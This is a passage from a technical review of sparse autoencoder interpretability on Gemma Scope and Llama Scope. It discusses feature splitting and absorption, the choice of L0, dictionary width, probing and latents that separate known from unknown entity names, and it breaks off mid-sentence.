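They detected such splits with a $k$-sparse probe, a linear probe that may use only $k$ latents, and counted a split whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, a second latent made almost no difference. They found more splits per letter, on average, in dictionaries with a lower L0. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses this test, which has become a standard measure of splitting.

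This kind of splitting is fairly harmless because both latents are easy to interpret, but it can still mislead a comparison between two sets of text. If one set is headlines in capitals and the other is ordinary text, latent 7657 would fire more on the headlines and latent 7112 less, even if both sets have equally many words starting with L.

### A missing "short"

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In the 16K dictionary at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a latent for words that start with S. It has an F1 of 0.81 and fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

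Latent 1085 also carries the first-letter information. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510, but the latent fires about five times as strongly. If latent 6510 has an activation of 1 on a typical S word and latent 1085 has an activation of 5 on "short", they contribute 0.52 and 0.60 respectively along the probe's direction.

To check that the language model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the effect on the answer. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the removed latent could change the output. Their measure was the logit (the model's raw score) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25:

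$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25} \sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

Removing latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Once the part of latent 1085's contribution that lies along the probe's direction was removed, zeroing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the spelling information in latent 1085, not whatever else the latent represents about the word.

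Absorption can make recall differ between the conditions being compared, in which case the formula above no longer applies. In the earlier example of female names and "Lily", the general latent has a recall of 1/3 in A and 1 in B, which is why its difference disappears.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. Feature 1 could be present only when feature 0 was, just as a token can be the word "short" only if it starts with S. The SAE had enough latents to give each feature its own, but absorption still occurred.

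The reason is that the encoder and decoder directions of a latent can differ. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the directions of the general and the specific feature, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_0 - \delta f_1$ | $f_0$ |
| Specific latent | $f_1$ | $f_1 + \delta f_0$ |

When both features are present with strength 1, the general latent has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

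$$(1 - \delta) f_0 + (f_1 + \delta f_0) = f_0 + f_1$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The sum of the two activations is $2 - \delta$, so an L1 penalty is lowest with full absorption. If both features are present on 10% of tokens and the general feature alone on another 20%, the average penalty falls from 0.4λ without absorption to 0.3λ with it.

This proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction be longer than one, which Gemma Scope does not allow. The conclusion still holds with directions of length one, because the specific latent then needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) under full absorption, which is less than 2.

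Gemma Scope's L0 penalty also encourages absorption, as in the "Lily" example. With TopK, absorption frees one of the K active slots for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE and in TopK SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B. Llama Scope was also trained with TopK, so it probably has the same problem.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, the toy SAE produced these activations:

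| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In the second row, the general latent still fires, but its activation is 78% lower than in the first row. The problem would not be visible from the firing rate, and in a ranking by mean activation the general feature would appear weaker wherever the specific one is present. In a JumpReLU dictionary, the threshold could turn this partial absorption into full absorption.

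The specific feature need not always appear with the general one. In another toy run, the general feature was absent for 5% of the specific feature's appearances. When both were present, the general latent's activation was 0.67 instead of 1.

### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate for each letter as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with a $k$-sparse probe, including any splits.
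2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would lower $m$.
4. Count a token as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens starting with the letter that the probe classified correctly.

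Absorption was more common in the 65K dictionaries than in the 16K ones, and at low L0. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern by layer. Chanin and colleagues consider their measure conservative because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17, because attention has moved the spelling information to a later token by about layer 18.

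*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, by kubadvorak, reports a replication on the 16K dictionaries at layer 12. The rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445, and the average was 3.2%. These rates may understate the problem for a single latent, because one frequent word could make up a large share of the texts in one condition.

*SAEBench* adapted the measure so that it works at every layer and also detects partial absorption and absorption by several latents. Instead of removing latents, this version looks at how much each one contributes along the probe's direction $p$:

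$$\text{share}_i = \frac{f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot p}{x \cdot p}$$

Among the seven kinds of SAE that it compared, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption.

The two measures can give different results on concepts other than spelling. When kubadvorak tested capitalisation, the measure based on contributions flagged 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. The measure based on removing latents flagged none of 727 tokens on Gemma 2 2B and none of 273 on the 9B model. The 9B model identified capitalisation correctly 91% of the time, and the removal measure found absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither a failure of the model nor a broken measure explains the zero.

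This may be because the dictionary spreads capitalisation over several latents, none of which is decisive. The test was small and covered only one property, but it gives a reason not to assume that spelling rates apply to concepts such as refusal or sarcasm. By contrast, the curve for last letters was much like the one for first letters.

Width also affects how well editing latents changes the model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the correct letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual activation. This worked better with the 16K dictionaries than with the 65K ones, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. Even in the best dictionaries, the edit succeeded completely for some words and had no effect on others.

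### Sensitivity beyond spelling

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed activations without a list of correct answers. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires.

They tested 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with 65K latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher average sensitivity. Both trends remained after they adjusted for how often the latents fire, so rarer latents don't fully explain the lower sensitivity of wide dictionaries.

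A low score could also mean that the new passages were poor imitations. To test this, Tian and colleagues showed human raters 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real activating passages and unrelated ones. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They judged only one of the 62 failed passages to be unrelated.

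The averages describe only some of the latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when a passage was cut short. This removed 51% of the sampled latents at a width of 65K and 79% at about a million. The remaining latents fire more often and depend less on long context, so sensitivity across a whole dictionary could be quite different.

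For an average latent, the loss of sensitivity matters little. If a concept appears in 80% of one set of texts and 40% of another, and the latent has no false positives, a sensitivity of 0.93 gives a difference of 0.37 between the sets, and 0.86 gives 0.34. But some latents are much less sensitive. In the canonical dictionary with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, yet 82 of these had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. A latent with a sensitivity of 0.2 would give a difference of only 0.08, even though its description looks right.

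Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, also became less sensitive as they got wider. Absorption is therefore probably not the only cause of missed activations.

### New latents and restated ones

Some latents in a wider dictionary are new, like Llama Scope's Brexit latent, while others restate what the narrower one already covers. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a test to tell these apart, which they call stitching. They add one latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow one and measure the reconstruction error:

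$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{narrow}} + f_i(x)\, d_i$$

If the error falls, the latent adds information the narrow dictionary lacked. If it rises, the narrow dictionary already covered that information, and the sum now includes it twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut. They call a latent novel if its decoder direction is not close to any direction in the narrow dictionary, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. For GPT-2 Small, the cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.7. An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the results of adding each latent of a 1,536-latent dictionary to one with 768 latents:

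| Highest cosine similarity with a narrow latent | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

By these counts, 43% of the wider dictionary's latents are novel. The shortcut identifies them well, but almost a third of the latents it classes as reconstruction latents also reduced the error, so many of those are not just duplicates of latents in the narrower dictionary.

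One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the narrow dictionary has a cosine similarity to it of only 0.35 and fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". By contrast, a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary corresponds to separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent dictionary.

Leask and colleagues got similar results with two Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,384 latents and the other with 32,768, but the cut-off was 0.4 instead of 0.7. Researchers matching latents across widths therefore can't assume that a cut-off from one model works for another.

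Some latents in wider dictionaries combine several concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary could use six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A wider one could use nine, one for each combination, so only one fires. The wider dictionary is sparser but has no latent for "blue".

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown is only partial. But when GPT-4o-mini was given a list of parts, it picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

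Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of basic concepts, and they recommend trying several, which Gemma Scope's range of widths allows.

There is also pressure in the other direction, towards merging specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse when one general latent is cheaper than several specific ones. They call this absorption too, though here the specific latents disappear into the general one. If $k$ related concepts are present at once and each has a distinctive part of size $\alpha$, using only the general latent is cheaper when

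$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold for λ is 0.50 for two concepts and 0.33 for four. Related concepts that often appear together are therefore more likely to share a latent, particularly in sparse dictionaries. According to this formula, merging never helps when only one concept is present at a time. But the formula doesn't include a limit on width, and a narrow dictionary may have to merge the concepts anyway.

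### A comparison with one latent or four

The following example uses invented numbers to show how splitting affects a ranked list. Conditions A and B have 100 texts each, and a concept appears in 80 texts in A and 40 in B. The concept has four variants, and each text with the concept contains exactly one of them. The firing rates of three unrelated latents, X, Y and Z, differ between A and B by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12 in every dictionary.

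| How the dictionary represents the concept | Texts where each latent fires (A / B) | Difference in firing rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 80 / 40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Four latents, evenly split | 20 / 10 for each | 0.10 for each | 4 to 7 |
| Four latents, unevenly split | 55 / 5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| | 10 / 10 | 0 | below Z |
| | 10 / 15 | −0.05 | below Z |
| | 5 / 10 | −0.05 | below Z |

If the concept is split evenly across latents, it falls from first place to below X, Y and Z, so a researcher who looks only at the top three latents would miss the largest difference between the conditions.

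An uneven split can be more informative than a single latent. Here it shows that the conditions differ mainly in one variant, which is 11 times as common in A, and a single latent would hide this. Whether a wider dictionary helps therefore depends on whether the conditions differ in the whole concept or in one part of it.

The effect of an even split also depends on how the researcher ranks the latents. If they all fire with the same strength, the results are:

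| Measure | One latent | Each of four latents |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in firing rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Ratio of firing rates | 2 | 2 |

The ratio does not change, but it has a different weakness. A latent that fires in three texts in A and one in B has a ratio of 3, which would rank it above the concept even though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Splitting also makes the difference harder to establish statistically. A standard test of two proportions gives a $z$-score of 5.8 for the single latent and 2.0 for each of the four. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of latents tested, the $z$-score must reach about 4.7 in a 16K dictionary and 4.9 in a 65K one. Reaching these thresholds would take about 65 texts per condition for the single latent in a 16K dictionary and about 620 for the four latents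 in a 65K one.

### Grouping related latents

Treating the four latents as a group solves much of this problem. If the group counts as active whenever any of its members fires, it is active in 80 texts in A and 40 in B, so the difference is again 0.40 for both the even and the uneven split. Adding the four firing rates gives the same result here, but would count a text twice if it contained two variants.

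Grouping cannot recover activations that every latent in the group misses. If each latent has a sensitivity of 0.86, the group's difference is 0.34. Including an unrelated latent can reduce the difference more. If the group also contains one that fires in half of all texts, regardless of the concept, the group is active in 90% of texts in A and 70% in B, so the difference falls to 0.20.

It is therefore important to choose the members carefully. Bussmann and Leask link each latent in the wide dictionary to every latent in the narrow one whose decoder direction is similar enough, and treat connected latents as a family. This needs no labels and would suit a case like the weekdays. It has two weaknesses:

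- **Absorbing latents may be left out.** Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, so it would probably fall short of the 0.4 cut-off for Gemma Scope.
- **Combined concepts can link unrelated families.** If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions, an equal mixture of the two has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. It would therefore connect them, and the nine combinations would join all the colours and shapes into one group.

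If labels are available, researchers can instead choose the group with a $k$-sparse probe, adding latents until F1 stops improving. This method may still leave out absorbing latents that each cover only one word, because each adds little to F1. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations avoids the problem if the researcher already knows which concept to look for. In the spelling test, it beat the latents in every dictionary.

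Whichever method the researcher uses, it is best to form the groups on one set of texts and measure the difference on another. Picking the latents that happen to differ most and then testing them on the same texts would exaggerate the difference.

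## Experiments on how many latents should fire

In the spelling test, latents tracked first letters best at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that the right L0 can be much higher and that most public dictionaries are too sparse. They find that when a dictionary is too sparse, each latent mixes several correlated concepts. Such a latent could rank at the top of a list of differences because of a concept its description does not mention.

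### A toy model with five features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with artificial activations made from known features. Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present 40% of the time, so two are present on average, and a perfect dictionary would have an L0 of 2. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

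The dictionaries were trained with BatchTopK, which allows a fractional L0. With an L0 of 2, each latent matched one feature. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 all gained a component of feature 0. The second dictionary started at the correct solution, so training introduced the error.

When feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents gained a negative component of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature. No mixing occurred when feature 0 was unrelated to the others. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

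### Fifty features

The larger toy model has 50 features with random correlations. The most common feature is present 34.5% of the time and the rarest 5%. The true L0 is 11.

| L0 of the dictionary | Latents after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | all mix several features, and those for common features are worst |
| 11 | each matches one feature |
| 18 | some mix features, but many are still correct |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then compared the dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 with the correct dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5. The trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88. Training minimises this error, so at this L0 it favours the wrong dictionary.

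This also undermines the common practice of plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the SAE design with the lower curve. Below the true L0, a design that found the correct features would look worse. We therefore can't tell whether JumpReLU or TopK has better latents from the evidence that JumpReLU reconstructs at least as well at equal L0.

### Why mixing lowers the error

A proof in the paper's appendix uses an example with two perpendicular features of strength 1, where only one latent may fire at a time. The mixed latent combines the two features' directions in the ratio 60 to 40.

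| Features present | How often | Error with a latent for feature 1 | Error with the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The pure latent reconstructs the input perfectly when feature 1 is alone but misses feature 2 entirely when both are present. The mixed latent always makes a small error. Squared error weights one large miss more heavily than several small ones, so the mixed latent has the lower loss overall.

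The example keeps the dictionary's other latent fixed on feature 2. If that latent could change too, the dictionary could reach zero error with one latent for feature 1 and one for the combination, but it would then have no latent for feature 2 alone.

The general version of the proof tilts latent $i$ slightly towards another feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ misses the cut. If $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features, the expected error changes at the rate

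$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

In every other case, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. A small tilt therefore lowers the overall error as long as $A$ sometimes happens, which it must if L0 is too low.

This proof assumes an SAE without biases, where tilting helps even if the two features are unrelated. In the toy model, however, unrelated features did not mix. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, because it can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. A latent then only has to correct for how that average changes when its own feature is present. This correction is positive for features that tend to occur together, negative for features that tend to exclude each other, and zero for unrelated features.

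An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post, suggests that the spare active latents allow many different dictionaries to reconstruct the input perfectly, so training does not favor the correct one. In the post's toy model, which had 20 features and a true L0 of 5, some latents were slightly wrong when the SAE's L0 was 6, and most were badly wrong when it was 8.

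### Starting point and width

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training in the 50-feature model. The dictionary recovered the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11. Llama Scope also lowered $K$ during training, which is the safer direction, but this helps only if its final value of 50 is not too low.

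The right L0 also depends on width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents mixed features least at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Some mixing remained because a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) also attributes to the reconstruction loss. If language models behave the same way, wider dictionaries need a higher L0, and Llama Scope's single value of 50 is unlikely to suit its 32K and 128K dictionaries equally well.

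### A diagnostic based on decoder directions

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

If two latents track perpendicular features, their cosine similarity is 0. If each also has a component of 0.3 along a third feature, the similarity rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average similarity, $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

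Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state several limits:

- In some language-model tests, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range of L0. It is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one.
- It agreed only imperfectly with performance on other tasks, particularly at high L0, so they recommend using it alongside such tasks.
- It requires a series of dictionaries that differ in L0.

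Gemma Scope already contains such series, and a researcher could compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each dictionary from its weights, without running the language model. Llama Scope has only one L0 per width, so the diagnostic can't show whether an L0 of 50 is too low.

### Tests on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained new dictionaries for their language-model tests rather than evaluating the released Gemma Scope or Llama Scope ones. For the main set, they trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents at a range of L0s, using 500 million tokens for each. This set covers layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller relative of Llama Scope's model.

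To measure quality, they used $k$-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks. Probe performance peaked at an L0 of about 200 in both models, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply in both once L0 fell below about 200. The $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve had a clear minimum near 200 for Llama, but for Gemma it was almost flat above 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that flat range.

They then compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training on a billion tokens. The two behaved similarly at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU did much better on the probing tasks and its $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU.

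Their explanation is that JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each latent. After training, a BatchTopK dictionary uses one threshold for all latents, which may be too low for some and too high for others. At an L0 of 750, the BatchTopK dictionary showed signs of both problems. They measured how strongly activations pointed along each decoder direction. Most values were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of large values also appeared.

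Llama Scope also has one threshold for all latents, so its dictionaries should behave more like the BatchTopK ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK but did not test this. Their JumpReLU result may not apply to Gemma Scope. They used a training method from Anthropic that lets gradients pass through the threshold to the other weights, whereas Gemma Scope's sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds.

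The appendix also surveys the L0 of public dictionaries listed by both Neuronpedia and SAELens. Most were below 100, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider 200–250 right for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This supports their claim that public dictionaries are sparser than their estimate, but it does not establish that each one is too sparse, because the survey mixes many dictionaries from different suites and the estimate comes from one layer of one model.

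### Probing with the released dictionaries

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma Scope itself in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They assembled 113 datasets, each with two classes of text, such as human-written and AI-generated. For each text, they encoded the last token with a dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They kept the $k$ latents whose mean activation differed most between the classes and trained a classifier on them.

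The selection step ranks latents by difference in mean activation, so the experiment also shows how well the top latents in such a ranking separate two conditions. The score was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random text from one class above a random text from the other.

Across all the dictionaries at this layer, a higher L0 gave better classifiers. Width hardly mattered, though narrower dictionaries were very slightly better on average. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the highest L0 available at each of three widths for their main tests. The trend is consistent with a best L0 near 200, but it can't show at what L0 performance would start to fall.

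They compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method, first from the ordinary ones alone and then with the SAE classifiers added. They chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered average test performance. The SAE classifiers did not help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. A replication on Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama Scope's 128K dictionary at layer 16, gave much the same result.

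When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens, the SAE classifiers beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But those baselines used only one token, and the share dropped to 8.7% after the researchers added a baseline that could also use every token.

Two of their examples show how a high-ranking latent can mislead:

- **Punctuation.** One latent separated human-written from AI-generated text with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.
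- **Language.** A latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. In a comparison of English and French property listings, it would suggest that only the English ones mention living rooms.

A higher L0 would not necessarily fix either problem, because the first comes from the texts and the second from a latent that covers a concept in only one language.

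### What each measure rewards

The studies disagree about the best L0 partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | What gives a high score | Best L0 | Dictionaries tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-letter F1 | one latent that fires on the right tokens and no others | 25–50 in layers 0–12, 50–100 in layers 13–25 | Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B |
| $k$-sparse probing | a few latents that together separate two classes | about 200 | trained for the study |
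| Probing on 113 datasets | the same | the highest available | Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B |
| $c_{\text{dec}}$ | decoder directions that are nearly perpendicular | about 200, or 250–300 for JumpReLU | trained for the study |

The first-letter test uses each latent's own threshold, so a latent that fires too often loses precision. A probe can use a different cut-off. For example, if a latent has a value of 2 on irrelevant tokens and 10 on relevant ones, firing on the irrelevant tokens lowers its F1 score in the first-letter test, but a probe can separate the two groups with a cut-off of 6.

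Experiments with known features support this explanation. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34. As they raised the L0 of their dictionaries from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell, as in the spelling test.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same data to check what probing measures. As L0 rose, the latents' directions continued to match the true features well, but their firing accuracy peaked and then declined. Probing scores followed the match in direction more closely than firing accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.46 respectively when each probe used four latents.

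A dictionary with an L0 of 200 may therefore have better directions, while one with an L0 of 50 may have latents that fire more selectively. If so, the best L0 depends on how a researcher ranks latents. The first-letter results are the better guide for ranking by firing rate, which depends on when each latent fires. Ranking by mean activation gives less weight to weak false activations, so the probing results are more relevant there. This is an inference from studies that also differ in width, training and tasks.

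Llama Scope's L0 of 50 and the 30 to 60 recommended for Gemma Scope 2 are both too low according to the probing results, but reasonable according to the first-letter results. Neither set of experiments used Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 to find the best L0, so neither shows which L0 is best for these suites. Researchers using Gemma Scope 2 can at least repeat a search with the dictionaries at a target L0 of 150, which McDougall and colleagues provide at four depths. Some dictionaries in the original Gemma Scope suite have an L0 of 200 or more.

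### A mixed latent in a comparison

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not compare conditions, so the following example is an inference with invented numbers. Suppose conditions A and B each have 100 texts, of which 30 are contracts. Formal language appears in 80 texts in A, including all 30 contracts, and in 40 texts in B, including only 10 contracts.

The contract and formality concepts have perpendicular directions, and each has a strength of 1 when present. The dictionary has a latent for contracts, but because the concepts are correlated, its direction is 0.8 times the contract direction plus 0.6 times the formality direction. Its pre-activation is 1.4 on a formal contract, 0.8 on an informal contract and 0.6 on any other formal text.

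| Latent for contracts | Texts where it fires (A / B) | Difference in firing rate | Mean activation (A / B) | Difference in mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 30 / 30 | 0 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0 |
| Mixed, threshold of 0.5 | 80 / 60 | 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Mixed, threshold of 0.7 | 30 / 30 | 0 | 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.12 |

The mixed latent is more active in condition A even though both conditions have the same number of contracts. Raising the threshold stops it from firing on other formal texts, which removes the difference in firing rate. But it still fires more strongly on formal contracts, so half the difference in mean activation remains.

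Reading the texts that activate the latent most would not reveal the problem, because they would all be formal contracts. A researcher would probably label the latent "contracts" and conclude that A contains more contracts. If the component were negative, the latent would instead look less active in the condition with more formal language.

The same change could also affect many latents, just as feature 0 mixed into the other four in the toy model. If latents for court rulings and academic prose also contain formality, they may rise in A too, and the list would seem to show several differences when there is only one. Steering with any of these latents would add formality along with the intended concept, so a steering test could seem to confirm the wrong label.

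Comparing the decoder directions of the top latents can hint that they share a component. Two latents that each have a formality component of 0.6 would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.36 if their other components were perpendicular or positively related. However, latents for contracts and court rulings may be similar just because both are legal texts. A researcher who suspects a particular concept can test for it more directly by holding it constant. Among formal contracts alone, the mixed latent has an activation of 1.4 in both conditions, so the difference disappears.

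## Known and unknown names across layers and sites

The spelling and L0 experiments mostly varied the dictionary at a given layer. Ferrando and colleagues instead searched the default dictionary at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B for latents that separate names the model has learned about from names it has not. They wanted to understand hallucination, in which a model gives a made-up answer instead of replying that it does not know.

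### Sorting the names

The names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 movies, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs came from Wikidata, a public database. The model completed sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". Ferrando and colleagues classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

This method sorts names by what the model can recall, so a name may count as known for one model and unknown for another. It mislabels some names, because a model can answer correctly by chance or recall only facts it wasn't asked about.

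### The separation score

For each name, Ferrando and colleagues encoded the residual stream at the name's last token. They scored each latent by its difference in firing rate, separately for each type of name, and kept the lowest of the four scores. For latent $i$ at layer $l$, the score for unknown names is

$$s_{l,i} = \min_{t}\big(p_{l,i}^{\text{unknown},\,t} - p_{l,i}^{\text{known},\,t}\big)$$

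where $t$ runs over players, movies, cities and songs. The score for known names reverses the subtraction. The latent with the highest score at any layer wins, after the filter for latents that fire on too many random tokens.

Taking the minimum favours latents that work for every type of name, as these invented scores show:

| Latent | Players | Movies | Cities | Songs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
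| P | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Q ranks higher because P, despite its higher average, hardly works for songs. Using the minimum also helps avoid choosing a latent that scores well only because of a quirk in one type of name. If unknown cities tended to have foreign names, for example, a latent for foreign words might separate known from unknown cities well but would probably fail on the other types.

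In Gemma 2 2B, the top-scoring latents were latent 7957 at layer 13 for known names and latent 11898 at layer 15 for unknown ones. The first fires on "Michael Jordan" and the second on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". With 16,384 latents at each of 26 layers, a search covers about 426,000 candidates, enough for some to score well by chance. However, both latents did better than chance when Che and Li (2026) tested them on 800 held-out names in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. The AUC was 0.87 for the known-name latent and 0.75 for the unknown-name latent, where 0.5 is chance.

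Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, and the figures include that model.

| Share of songs that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-name latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-name latent | 6% | 22% | 13% |

In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activated neither the known-name latent nor the unknown-name latent, so an inactive unknown-name latent does not mean that the name is known.

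On ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given the token was below 0.07 for all six latents. This suggests that the latents don't simply activate on tokens that are hard to predict, which are more common in unfamiliar names.

### From layer to layer

In Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores rose with depth until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Latents in early layers separated known from unknown names less well and tended to work only for some types of name. Latents that worked across types appeared in the middle layers. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

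Uneven L0 is unlikely to explain the whole rise. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) lists the default dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The L0 of these dictionaries varies between 59 and 141 in layers 0 to 4 but stays between 68 and 83 in layers 5 to 24, which include the last part of the rise and almost all of the plateau.

A study of a single layer would have missed different things depending on the layer:

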